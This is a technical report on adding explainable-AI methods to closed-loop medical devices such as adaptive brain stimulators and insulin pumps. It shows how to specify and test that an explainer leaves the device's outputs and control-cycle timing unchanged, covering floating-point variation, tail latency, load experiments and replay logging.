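# Explaining real-time safety-critical AI without changing its outputs or timing

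## Closed-loop medical devices and the case for explaining them without changing them

A closed-loop medical device repeatedly measures the patient, computes a treatment and delivers it without a person approving each step. One example is an insulin pump that sets its own dose from glucose sensor readings. Sovrano, Lognoul and Vilone (2024), in *Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices*, distinguish such devices from open-loop and semi-closed-loop ones. An open-loop device, such as an electrocardiogram, produces a trace for a clinician, who then decides what to do. A semi-closed-loop device calculates what the patient should do, and the patient does it by hand.

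One round of measuring, computing and acting is a control cycle, and its length is the cycle period. Every cycle has a deadline, the latest moment at which the output is still useful. Some devices compute the treatment from a short rule. Others, mostly still in research, use a machine-learned model with several thousand internal numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at those numbers why the device raised a dose. Explainable AI is the field that tries to answer such questions. Its methods take computing time, and some replace the model with a simpler one, but a device that has passed a clinical trial has to keep behaving as it did in the trial. The problem is how to explain such a system without changing its outputs or timing. Any AI system that acts many times a minute, and can do harm by acting late or differently, poses the same problem.

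### Three devices and their control cycles

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses through leads in the brain. Conventional stimulation delivers the same pulses all day, while adaptive stimulation changes their strength as brain activity changes. The adaptive kind is now a commercial product, and Medtronic (2025) announced its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 24 February 2025. According to Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson’s disease* (2025), the company attributed the approval to results from ADAPT-PD, a trial with 68 patients who already had stimulators.

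*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trial device works. The leads that deliver the pulses also pick up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of the neurons around them, which the device samples 250 times a second. It then computes the power in a band 5 Hz wide, chosen for each patient between 8 and 30 Hz because power in that region tends to rise when symptoms do. It averages the power every 100 milliseconds and compares it with a threshold. The fast mode has one threshold. If the power stays above it for longer than a set time (200 to 500 milliseconds), the stimulation rises to an upper limit within 250 milliseconds, and if the power stays below it, the stimulation falls to a lower limit. The slow mode has two thresholds. The stimulation rises when the power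 is above the upper one, falls when it is below the lower one, and holds in between. By default, the slow mode ramps up over 2.5 minutes and down over 5 minutes. The clinician sets the limits and thresholds for each patient. The FDA approval covers one fast and one slow algorithm, according to Parkinson's NSW's *New Treatment can Adjust to Parkinson's Symptoms in Real Time*.

The cycle period is about 100 milliseconds if measured between fresh readings, although the treatment changes more slowly. The controller uses no machine learning and only compares one number with one or two others.

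Insulin pumps are far slower. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm picks a dose, and the pump delivers it. The Omnipod 5 adjusts insulin every 5 minutes (*Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*), and the CamAPS FX every 8 to 12 minutes (*Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*). Two kinds of algorithm dominate, and *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller responds to how far glucose is from its target now, the accumulated distance in the past, and how fast glucose is changing. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose, then picks the dose that should keep the forecast nearest the target.

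Published sources disagree on whether any marketed insulin pump runs on machine learning. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2024), a survey of commercial systems, lists the MiniMed pumps as PID and the Control-IQ, CamAPS FX and Omnipod 5 as predictive control. It describes only Diabeloop's DBLG1 as machine learning within a physiological framework. But *Comparison of the night-time effectiveness in achieving glycemic targets in adults* classifies the DBLG1 as model predictive control, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether a learned network sets the dose. Several of these systems also adapt. The CamAPS FX continually recalculates the patient's insulin sensitivity, so the same glucose reading can lead to different doses in March and in June.

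The third device is a ventilator running INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated mode on Hamilton Medical's intensive care machines. According to the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, it takes in airway pressures, the patient's own breathing activity, blood oxygen from a pulse oximeter and the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. It then sets the size and rate of breaths, the oxygen fraction, and the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath out. It adapts with each breath, or every four seconds at fifteen breaths a minute. The rules come from the medical literature. *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements* names the Otis equation, which finds the combination of breath size and rate that requires the least work; the Mead equation, used to keep the driving pressure low; and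 published tables that pair oxygen fraction with pressure.

None of these three needs much of an explainer. For a PID pump, printing the three terms beside the dose fully accounts for how the controller calculated it. The case for a more elaborate explainer rests on future devices, because there are real incentives to use more complicated controllers. In a randomised crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, patients spent 74.4% of the time in the target glucose range under personalised predictive control and 63.7% under PID. In a pilot trial from the same review, a neural network came close to matching predictive control (86.1% against 87.5% of time in range) with one-sixth of the computation. That saving is attractive for a small battery-powered device, but it means replacing a model that has a physiological meaning with one that doesn't. In brain stimulation, *Transformer-based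 long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* applies a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to forecasting the signal that today's devices merely compare with a threshold. These are research results, and the pilot in particular was small and short, but printing three terms would not explain a device that used either network.

### What an explanation is, and who asks for one

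Sovrano and colleagues treat an explanation as an answer to a question that leaves the person who asked with some understanding. That sounds loose, but it is useful, because different methods answer different questions. Suppose a future stimulator uses a neural network with inputs for beta power (13 to 30 Hz), wrist movement and time of day, and it has just raised the current from 2.0 to 2.6 milliamperes. (The numbers are invented.)

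An attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Here it might assign 0.5 of the rise to beta power, 0.2 to the still wrist, and -0.1 to the late hour. SHAP, the best-known attribution software, calculates these numbers using a method from game theory. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate the network. People read the tree instead of the network and find rules such as "if beta is above this level and the wrist is still, raise the current." A counterfactual is a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, if beta power had been a fifth lower, the current would have stayed at 2.0.

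Each form of explanation can mislead in a different way. The attribution shows what the network relied on, which may be unrelated to the cause of the patient's stiffness. The surrogate is informative only where it agrees with the network. A counterfactual can describe a state that no body could be in, such as beta power a fifth lower with every other signal unchanged.

Sovrano and colleagues also distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global explanations, which concern the whole model. They further separate ante-hoc methods, which build a model that people can read from the start, from post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model from outside. The PID pump is ante-hoc. The rest of the problem mostly calls for post-hoc methods, because the finished and validated model must not change.

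Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, argue that clinicians, patients, developers and regulators want different things from an explanation. A regulator may want traceable documentation of the model, a clinician may want to see how neural features relate to symptoms, and a patient may want a short reason on which to base consent. Hardly any of these people could use an explanation within the control cycle, because the device produces ten readings a second and no one can read explanations that fast. A neurologist adjusting settings in the clinic might want a summary within seconds, and an investigator reconstructing an injury can wait for days.

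### The requirement

Schopp and her co-authors make the demand most clearly in a viewpoint published in March 2026. They write that producing an explanation must not make the model less accurate, less stable or slower to respond, and that this matters most in devices such as closed-loop neurostimulators, which act in real time and can injure a patient. The paper's word for the speed of response is latency. Latency is the delay between a reading and the response to it. They call methods that satisfy the demand "fidelity-preserving".

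The paper names two routes but does not develop either. The first is post-hoc attribution, in which a separate explainer approximates the relation between neural signals and outputs without interfering with the device's responsiveness. The second is a hybrid that combines an interpretable surrogate with a high-performing black box. The paper includes a reference design called NeuroXplain and a dashboard mock-up with dummy data, but no working implementation or measurements of delay or accuracy. It also gives no figures for the three properties, so a developer who wants to comply has to decide alone how many milliseconds of extra latency count as a compromise.

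Taken literally, the demand is also weaker than it looks, because accuracy is an average. If two yes-or-no detectors are each correct on 95% of readings but make their mistakes at different moments, they disagree on one reading in ten. At ten readings a second, that is one disagreement every second on average. A developer could swap one detector for the other, report that accuracy and latency had not changed, and deliver a noticeably different treatment. For a device whose safety evidence comes from a trial of one particular model, the sensible standard is stricter. The outputs and their timing should be the same whether or not the explainer is running. This property is called non-interference here, and it protects the deployed model, meaning the exact trained, converted and compiled model that runs in the device as validated.

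In the hybrid route, a surrogate can meet that standard if it runs beside the black box, reads the same inputs and never touches the output. It cannot if it takes over some of the decisions, such as the easy ones, because the combination is then a new controller and needs validation as one. The viewpoint's word "combine" could mean either design. Post-hoc attribution may also fall short of the standard. It leaves the model unchanged, but an explainer running on the same chip uses the same processor time, memory and battery.

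Developers can avoid the conflict between explaining a device and leaving it unchanged by building a readable model from the start. This is a serious option for a new device, and the insulin and ventilator makers have in effect taken it. It helps less with a black box that is already validated and in use in patients. The trial comparing predictive control with PID also showed that the simplest controller can keep patients in the target range for fewer hours.

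### Two meanings of fidelity

This literature uses "fidelity" in two senses, and the same viewpoint contains both. In "fidelity-preserving", it means that the device should keep performing as it did before anyone tried to explain it. In a later discussion of how to test explanations, the "technical fidelity of explanations" means how well an explanation represents the model's logic. To keep these two independent properties apart, this report calls the second one faithfulness from here on.

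An explanation of the Parkinson's stimulator can be false even if producing it leaves the device undisturbed. In the fast mode, as Stanslaski and colleagues describe it, a threshold crossing in one half of the brain changes the stimulation in both halves. Software on a laptop could read the device's records afterward and explain each change in stimulation on the left side by the signal on that side. This could not disturb the stimulation, which would already be over. But the explanation would be wrong whenever the right side triggered the change, and it would often look plausible because the left-side signal would always show some activity at the time.

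A faithful explanation can still disrupt a device's timing if the chip is slow. Suppose a network with twenty inputs takes 8 milliseconds to run, and the explainer blanks out each input in turn, runs the network again and records how far the output moves. These measurements accurately describe how the network behaves with each input missing, but the twenty extra runs take 160 milliseconds. If they share the processor with the controller and finish before it releases its output, the next reading arrives while the device is still working on the last one, and the stimulation comes late. The device then no longer does what its makers validated. In an insulin pump with a five-minute cycle, the same 160 milliseconds would make no difference to the patient, so whether a method is too slow depends on the device's cycle period.

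A developer therefore has to prove, with separate tests, that the explainer doesn't change the device's outputs or timing and that its explanations are true. Explanations can be false even if the device's outputs are the same with and without the explainer, and an explainer that scores well for faithfulness can still delay the device.

### How often anyone has tried

The best count of explanation methods in this area comes from *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026), a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results. On 12 January 2025, the reviewers searched five databases for work on brain stimulators, brain–computer interfaces and similar devices that mentioned machine learning or closed-loop control in a clinical setting. They left "explainability" out of the search terms because researchers often use such methods without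 using the word. The search returned 815 records, and 161 studies remained after screening, all published since 2010 and based on human subjects or human data. A second check covered a random tenth of the articles.

Of the 161 studies, 14 (about 9%) used any explanation method. Six reported feature importance, a ranking of inputs by how much the model depends on them. Four used SHAP, and two used what the reviewers call "feature relevance". One used Grad-CAM, an image-recognition technique that traces which parts of the input drove a network's answer, and one used a method its developers call generative causal explanation. The count is generous, because one of the two "feature relevance" studies used an algorithm for choosing inputs before training, which the reviewers concede is not a standard explanation method.

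Among the fourteen models in the review, one predicted complications of brain surgery from facts such as age and body mass index, another predicted how patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder would fare, and two estimated the severity of tinnitus and of obsessive-compulsive disorder. None of these four models decides, cycle by cycle, what a device does next, so an analyst can explain them offline without a tight deadline. A few of the others come closer to a controller. One group mapped which signals from the surface of the brain mattered most to a model that decodes intended hand movement, and two tried to tell from brain signals or a hand task whether a patient's Parkinson's medication was working, which an adaptive stimulator could use. But a map of important signals is still a global explanation of what a model has learned. In its account of the fourteen models, the review does not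 describe an explainer running alongside a device while it treats a patient.

The 9% describes research on complicated algorithms, not products, and much of that research is far from clinical use. The reviewers excluded threshold-based algorithms, so the count leaves out the method used in the approved Parkinson's stimulator. Of the 161 studies, 71 covered brain–computer interfaces, 42 covered deep brain stimulation and only 5 covered responsive neurostimulation, which detects the onset of an epileptic seizure and delivers a pulse in response. Healthy people were the most common group of subjects.

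To explain why there are so few, Schopp and colleagues point first to hardware in their review, along with the trade-off between readable and high-performing models and the different priorities of clinicians and developers. Four of the studies reported difficulty with real-time decoding, for instance in systems that must immediately turn a paralysed patient's intention into movement. Five reported that implants had limited memory, energy and computing power. Their examples included seizure detectors that performed better but had shorter battery life, and implants that could hold only slimmed-down networks.

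Those limits apply to running the model, however, and it was the reviewers who extended them to explainers. That is reasonable for an explainer inside the implant, because if the network barely fits, a second program will not. But it is a weak reason for the missing 91%, since most of these researchers had recordings on an ordinary computer and could have run SHAP on them overnight. The viewpoint of March 2026, which shares two authors with the review, puts more weight on a different cause, that existing methods expose the structure of an algorithm but do little for clinical reasoning, so clinicians have little use for the result. That fits the pattern better, though neither paper tests it.

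Explainable AI is no further along in insulin delivery. The most relevant system that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues discuss explained its insulin recommendations using a quantity related to the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based. Junior clinicians who used it adjusted doses more accurately. But its patients had type 2 diabetes and were in hospital, with a doctor between the recommendation and the dose. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues warn that the study does not show that explainable AI is established in closed-loop pumps.

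## Specifying and testing that outputs and timing stay the same

To test for non-interference, a developer must first decide how similar two outputs must be to count as the same, and how much later an output may arrive. The same weights and input can produce outputs that differ in the last digits, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the result. In the common 64-bit number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neural network adds up thousands of products for each output, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and sometimes what else the library is computing.

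### How similar the outputs must be

Let $y_{\text{off}}$ be the output for a reading with the explainer switched off, and $y_{\text{on}}$ the output for the same reading with it running. The strictest standard requires the two to be bit-identical, meaning that every binary digit matches. A looser standard requires $|y_{\text{on}} - y_{\text{off}}|$ to be at most $\varepsilon$ for every reading, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance the developer fixes in advance. A third standard requires only the same action, so that the patient receives the same treatment once the device has rounded the output or compared it with a threshold.

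Bit-identical outputs meet all of these standards, but outputs that only match within a tolerance can lead to different actions. If the treatment threshold is 0.5, a change in output from 0.4999 to 0.5001 changes the treatment, even though a much larger change from 0.6 to 0.9 does not.

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 and changed only the library that does the arithmetic. All 1,000 outputs changed and so failed the bit-identical standard, but they all met the same-action standard because no predicted class changed. On average, the outputs agreed in 15 of the 23 binary digits that hold a number's precision, or to about one part in 33,000. In the worst case they agreed in only three, which allows a difference of about 12%.

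Requiring only the same action is enough if nothing else uses the raw output. Often other components do use it, such as the anomaly detectors and audit logs that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra mention. A network that carries an internal state from one cycle to the next also feeds small differences into its later outputs. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ suits a device that adjusts its treatment smoothly, provided the developer can justify $\varepsilon$ clinically. But few devices adjust perfectly smoothly. If a stimulator can set its current only in steps of 0.1 milliamperes, 2.0499 becomes 2.0 and 2.0501 becomes 2.1, so each rounding boundary is a small threshold.

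Bit-identity is the strictest standard and the easiest to check, because a program can compare the outputs with and without the explainer, and nobody has to judge how much difference is safe. It is the sensible starting point for an explainer that is supposed to leave the model unchanged, since both runs use the same chip, library and compiled model. A developer who uses a looser standard should be able to identify what causes the outputs to differ.

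Integer arithmetic makes bit-identity much easier. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their classifier to 8-bit integers, its outputs were identical with both libraries and on four different boards, because integer sums need no rounding and come out the same in any order. Two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, also gave identical outputs on two generations of ARM chip, for 500 images each. However, converting to integers changed the predicted class for 27 of 1,000 images in the small classifier, and for 40 and 34 of 500 in the larger networks, so the conversion has to happen before the clinical trial. Outputs can also still differ on some x86 chips, the family found in most PCs, because these chips cap certain intermediate sums at 32,767 and the order of the additions determines which sums reach the cap.

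### How similar the timing must be

At minimum, the explainer must never make the device miss a deadline that it would otherwise have met. This requirement is not enough alone, because an output that used to arrive after 11 milliseconds and now arrives after 95 still meets a deadline of 100 but has lost almost all of its margin. A specification therefore also needs to limit tail latency, the delay of the slowest cycles. Developers usually give tail latency as a percentile, such as the 99th, which is the delay that 99% of cycles do not exceed.

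Jitter, the variation in timing from one cycle to the next, can do harm even when no output is late. Suppose a controller responds to how fast a signal is rising, and calculates that rate as if its readings were always 100 milliseconds apart. If one reading comes after 130 milliseconds, the signal has had 30% longer to rise, and the controller overestimates the rate by 30%.

The timings with and without the explainer are equivalent if the explainer causes no additional late cycles and raises neither the chosen percentiles nor the jitter by more than a stated margin. A reasonable margin is the variation between two runs without the explainer.

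Average latency cannot replace these limits, because it can look good even when one cycle is very slow. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating healthcare AI before deployment, defines latency as the mean time over repeated calls. By that definition, a device that takes 10 milliseconds on 99 cycles and 500 on the hundredth has a latency of 14.9 milliseconds.

*XAI-on-RAN* (2025), which proposes explainable AI for mobile phone networks, breaks the delay down as

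$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{inf}} + T_{\text{xai}} + T_{\text{comm}},$$

where the terms are the time to run the model, to explain its output and to communicate. The formula describes a system that waits for the explanation before it acts. A closed-loop device can release its output first, which removes $T_{\text{xai}}$ from the sum. But if an explainer on the same chip is still working when the next cycle begins, $T_{\text{inf}}$ grows. That is why a developer has to measure the model's own running time with the explainer on, even if the treatment never waits for an explanation.

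### How an explainer changes the numbers

Retraining is the most drastic way to change a model's outputs. Some methods train a network to predict and explain at the same time, for example by adding a second output for the explanation. The new network has different weights, so it is no longer the model from the trial. Even repeating the original training would not bring that model back. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

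A network's outputs can also change when its weights stay the same. Before a network goes onto a device, a compiler translates it into operations for the chip and merges neighbouring operations to save time. This merging removes intermediate results that many explainers need. If a developer exposes one of them as an extra output, the compiler may have to keep the operations separate and choose routines that add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists merged operations among the reasons why one medical model gives different results on different installations. The developer therefore has to treat a network with an extra output as a new build and compare it with the old one.

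*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that some libraries choose their routines just before the model runs, by timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. An explainer running on the same chip at that moment could change which candidate is fastest, and the outputs would then differ until the next restart. Fixing the choice of routines when building the software removes this risk.

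Explainers such as SHAP run the model on many altered copies of a reading. Putting the real reading in the same batch as its copies uses the chip more efficiently, but it can slightly change the model's output. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) tested the basic operation by multiplying the same list of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch, and the results differed slightly. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces one such case to the code, where the batch size determines how many pieces the library divides a sum into. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as finding that the outputs of language models served from ordinary processors (CPUs) also vary with batch size. The remedy is to run the real reading alone, as in the trial, and the copies in a separate call.

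Sharing memory can change an output by more than its last digit. If a network carries an internal state and the explainer runs the controller's own copy of the network twenty extra times, the state advances by twenty steps, and the next treatment depends on readings that never occurred. The two programs can also run out of memory, which can crash the controller and stop its output. *Scalpel* (2025), a study of deep-learning software for cars, traced three of 16 crashes to failed memory allocation in the code that optimises the model, and it lists limited memory as a separate cause of crashes.

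### From the last digit to a different treatment

Most rounding differences have no effect on the patient. Wang and colleagues explain that a difference becomes visible only when it moves the output across a decision boundary. In one of their examples, a model labelled an abdominal CT scan correctly on one graphics processor (GPU) but labelled it as a chest X-ray when two GPUs shared the work.

A future brain stimulator might apply the rule of today's fast mode to a network's output. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the current rises after four successive outputs above 0.5. Three have already exceeded it, and the fourth is 0.5000001 with the explainer off and 0.4999999 with it on. With the explainer off, the current climbs to its upper limit within a quarter of a second, but with it on, the count restarts and the current stays low for at least another 400 milliseconds. By then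 the brain has received different stimulation, so the next readings differ by more than rounding error.

How often this happens depends on how much time the output spends near the threshold. If outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the explainer shifts them by a millionth, the original and shifted outputs land on opposite sides of the threshold about once in a million readings. At ten readings a second, that is slightly less than once a day. A shift thirty times larger, roughly what 15 matching binary digits allow, raises the rate to about 26 times a day. The rate could be higher in a closed loop, because stimulation pushes the signal down when it is above the threshold and lets it rise when it is below, which tends to keep it near the threshold.

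The measurements by Wang and colleagues do not give a rate for such a device. In their image tests, they searched for small pixel changes that made two installations disagree. They found such changes for 21% to 27% of images with ResNet-18, a standard classifier, so boundary cases are easy to find if someone looks for them. Their tests on unaltered medical questions are more relevant. One medical language model gave different outputs on a standard installation and a two-GPU installation for 12,409 of 48,622 questions, or about 26%. A language model adds each word it chooses to its input before choosing the next, so one changed word can change everything after it. Similarly, each dose from a closed-loop device affects the readings that determine the next dose. But the two installations in that test differed far more than a device with and without an explainer should.

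A single switch between treatments at the threshold is unlikely to injure anyone, because a signal that close to the boundary gives little reason to prefer either one. But after such a switch, no one can claim that the device behaves as it did in the trial, or separate the effect of the explainer from that of the changed treatment.

### Testing with the explainer off, on and overloaded

For the same reason, a developer can't test non-interference by comparing two patients, or one patient on two days. The test needs recorded readings, which stay the same whatever the device does. The recording should include many readings near each threshold. Every run must start from the same internal state, use the same compiled model and deliver the readings at the device's real rate.

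Testing should begin by comparing two runs without the explainer. *God Does Not Play Dice* distinguishes variation caused by batches from variation between runs set up identically, which can occur when parallel parts of a calculation add to the same total in no fixed order. If the two runs disagree, the developer has to remove that variation or give up on bit-identity before testing the explainer.

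The explainer works as intended in the next run and is overloaded in the last. During the overloaded run, it should explain every cycle with its most computationally demanding settings, fill the memory it can access, and at some point hang or crash. This run matters because explainers will eventually malfunction, and the treatment has to continue when they do.

After each run, a program compares every output and the final treatment command with those from the run without the explainer. It also compares the whole distribution of delays, including the maximum, the number of late cycles and the most late cycles in a row. One late cycle may be harmless if the device holds its previous setting, but ten in a row leave a 10 Hz device without a new decision for a second.

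Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that their Raspberry Pi reached 88 to 91 °C under sustained work and that its speed varied as a result, so it is better to alternate the two kinds of run than to do all of one kind first. In another of their experiments, the software accepted a request for one arithmetic library but silently used a different one. A tester who trusted the request would have compared a library with itself and reported perfect agreement, so the log has to record which library actually ran.

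*MIRROR* (2026), an internship project, compares a chest X-ray classifier's outputs and timing with and without the explainer Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM ran after the classifier had finished, and no reported probability changed by as much as 0.001 across 24 X-rays. The classifier took about 100 milliseconds either way, and Grad-CAM added another 36 to 41. The comparison is a useful check for programming errors, which is its only stated purpose. It can't support much more, because Grad-CAM never ran at the same time as the classifier and the paper gives only mean times.

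### What ordinary load does to timing

The closest experiment on a device-like system tested competing software other than explanation software. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran MobileNetV2 on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer with a GPU and an ordinary processor (CPU) that share memory. The model ran on the GPU and the CPU in turn, with a cycle period of 100 milliseconds.

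To measure whether load changed the outputs, Swami defines a Safety-Threshold Exceedance Rate (STER). For input $i$ under load $c$, the model assigns a probability $\sigma(y_i^c)_k$ to each class $k$. The deviation is the largest change in any of these from a reference $\bar{\sigma}_{i,k}$ recorded without load:

$$\delta_i = \max_k \left| \sigma(y_i^c)_k - \bar{\sigma}_{i,k} \right|$$

The STER is the share of the $N$ runs in which the deviation exceeds 0.05:

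$$\text{STER} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\delta_i > 0.05]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A system passes if its STER is zero and its 99th-percentile latency is at most 100 milliseconds.

Each condition consisted of ten trials of 500 images. In tests of both processors, Swami loaded the CPU to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, then combined 75% CPU use with half-full memory, four Bluetooth connections and disk writes. In the GPU tests only, he also filled up to 90% of the memory, ran up to four other models on the GPU, and added Wi-Fi traffic and up to six Bluetooth connections.

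The STER was zero in every condition, and no deviation exceeded 0.025 in 107,500 runs. The timing was another matter:

| Load | GPU mean (ms) | CPU mean (ms) | CPU 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| CPU 25% | about 10.6 | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| CPU 50% | about 10.6 | 57.8 | 115.8 |
| CPU 75% | about 10.6 | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| CPU 100% | about 10.6 | 70.9 | 117.0 |
| Combined | 10.6 | 104.0 | 165.1 |

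The row for 25% load matters most to anyone planning to run an explainer on a spare quarter of a processor. The mean was a third of the budget, but the 99th percentile exceeded the budget. Raising the load from 25% to 100% added less than 6 milliseconds to the 99th percentile. On the GPU path, the 99th percentile stayed at 10.9 milliseconds.

Swami's description of the combined result, that 1% of runs exceed the budget by 65%, is accurate but understates the failure, because the mean is also over budget. According to a caption in the paper, run time crosses the 100-millisecond line at the 75th percentile, so about one cycle in four is late. With an average of 104 milliseconds of work arriving every 100 milliseconds, a device that had to process every reading would be a full cycle behind after 2.5 seconds and more than two minutes behind after an hour.

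The finding about outputs is weaker than a STER of zero suggests, because the STER ignores deviations within a wide limit of 5%. A probability that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as stable even though it crosses a threshold of 0.5. Swami recommends the measure for catching shifts that accuracy tests miss and gives a shift of 4.99% as an example, but the STER would miss that shift too. On the CPU path, the mean deviation was zero to four decimal places, well within the limit. The GPU path deviated by 0.018 on average even without load, which is enough to move a probability across a nearby threshold. Swami attributes this deviation to floating-point variance without tracing it further.

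The experiment has other limits, many of which the paper acknowledges. One author ran it on one board and reported no confidence intervals. It tested MobileNetV2, a general image classifier, on everyday photographs. The GPU and CPU paths used different software and numerical precision, and only the GPU times included preparing the image, so the near-tenfold difference between them under combined load does not measure the effect of separate hardware. Comparing the CPU path at rest and under load avoids that problem and gives the stronger result.

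The loads tested did not include an explainer. The closest were other models running on the GPU, which according to Swami affected neither outputs nor latency. That is surprising for programs that share a GPU, and the paper does not tabulate the latencies for that condition. A developer should repeat the measurement with the actual explainer before relying on this result.

Swami presents the joint test of outputs and timing as a way to meet the FDA's draft guidance on robustness, and links it to IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. Some of his clause numbers are wrong. He cites clause 5.7 for integration testing and 5.8 for system testing, but the table of contents in IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) lists these under 5.6 and 5.7, and 5.8 covers software release. He also cites clause 6.3.2 as requiring timing verification, but 6.3 is in the maintenance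 chapter and covers implementing modifications. He cannot be citing a newer edition, because the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, expects that the second edition may not appear until 2029. The errors don't affect his measurements, but a manufacturer should not copy the references into a submission.

### How many late cycles a test can rule out

A system that passes Swami's timing criterion may still be late often. A device that runs at 10 Hz completes 864,000 cycles a day. If its 99th-percentile latency equals the deadline, 1% of those cycles, or 8,640, can be late, an average of one every ten seconds. For an insulin pump with a five-minute cycle, the same criterion allows about three late cycles a day. The percentile in a specification has to be based on how many late cycles the patient can tolerate.

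Suppose a test finds no late cycles at all. If each cycle has probability $p$ of being late and the cycles are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cycles is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero late cycles in 30,000 therefore puts an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate, which at 10 Hz still permits about 86 late cycles a day. A test with no late cycles has to last three times as long as the period in which one would be acceptable. Showing that a device is late at most once a day takes about three days of testing, and at most once a year takes about three years, although the testing can be split across several devices.

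The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that cycles are independent. Late cycles come in clusters, because whatever delays one cycle, such as a long disk write, is often still going on during the next. At 10 Hz, 30,000 consecutive cycles take only 50 minutes, so they may miss a task that runs once a night. A tester should spread the cycles over the situations in which the device will operate and deliberately trigger the rare ones.

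The same reasoning applies to outputs. Swami's CPU path completed 30,000 runs without a deviation above the limit, but those runs used only 500 different images. If deviations depend on the input, repeating an image adds little evidence, and 500 independent images without a deviation only put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the deviation rate. For the 24 X-rays in *MIRROR*, the upper bound is about 12%.

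Worst-case execution time analysis avoids the sampling problem by calculating an upper limit on cycle time instead of waiting for the slowest cycle to occur. An analysis tool follows every path through the program, with a cap on how often each loop can repeat. It adds up the longest time each instruction could take on the processor and finds the slowest path. If the tool's description of the processor is correct, no cycle can take longer than the calculated limit. Swami mentions the method, citing a 2008 survey by Wilhelm and colleagues, but does not apply it.

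Neural networks are convenient for one half of this analysis and awkward for the other. Most perform the same number of multiplications whatever the input, so there are few paths to follow. The time for each step is harder to pin down, because fetching a number from memory can take a few processor cycles or several hundred, depending on what other programs are doing. A limit that assumes the controller has the chip to itself is no longer valid once an explainer runs beside it. The condition for meeting the deadline $D$ is then

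$$C + I \le D,$$

where $C$ is the controller's worst-case time alone and $I$ is the longest total delay that the explainer can cause. Finding $I$ is feasible on a simple microcontroller. On a chip like the Jetson's, with several cores, shared memory and a GPU whose internal workings are only partly public, the analyst has to make such cautious assumptions that the limit may be several times the longest delay anyone has measured.

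On a 10 Hz device with a small network, even a very cautious calculated time limit may fit within each cycle. If it does, the developer can use that limit as the guarantee and check it with the recorded-input test. A single measured cycle above the limit would prove the description of the processor wrong.

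## Recording decisions so that they can be explained later

The easiest way to limit the delay $I$ that an explainer can cause is to run no explainer on the device. In this approach, called replay, the device records what went into each decision, and an analyst later runs a copy of the deployed model on the recorded data. The copy has no deadline, so an explainer can take hours and use twenty or even twenty thousand extra runs per reading without delaying a treatment. The recorder does far less work than an explainer, but it still uses processor time, memory and battery, and a poorly designed one can make the device miss a deadline.

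### What exact replay needs

Replay is exact if the copy's outputs match the device's bit for bit. In a device with a learned model, control cycle $t$ looks like this:

$$(y_t, h_t) = F_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1}, s_t, r_t), \qquad a_t = L(y_t, a_{t-1}, s_t)$$

The deployed model $F_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes the inputs $x_t$, the internal state $h_{t-1}$ from the previous cycle, the settings $s_t$ and any random numbers $r_t$, and produces the raw output $y_t$ and a new state. The safety limits $L$ then turn the raw output into the action $a_t$ that the patient receives.

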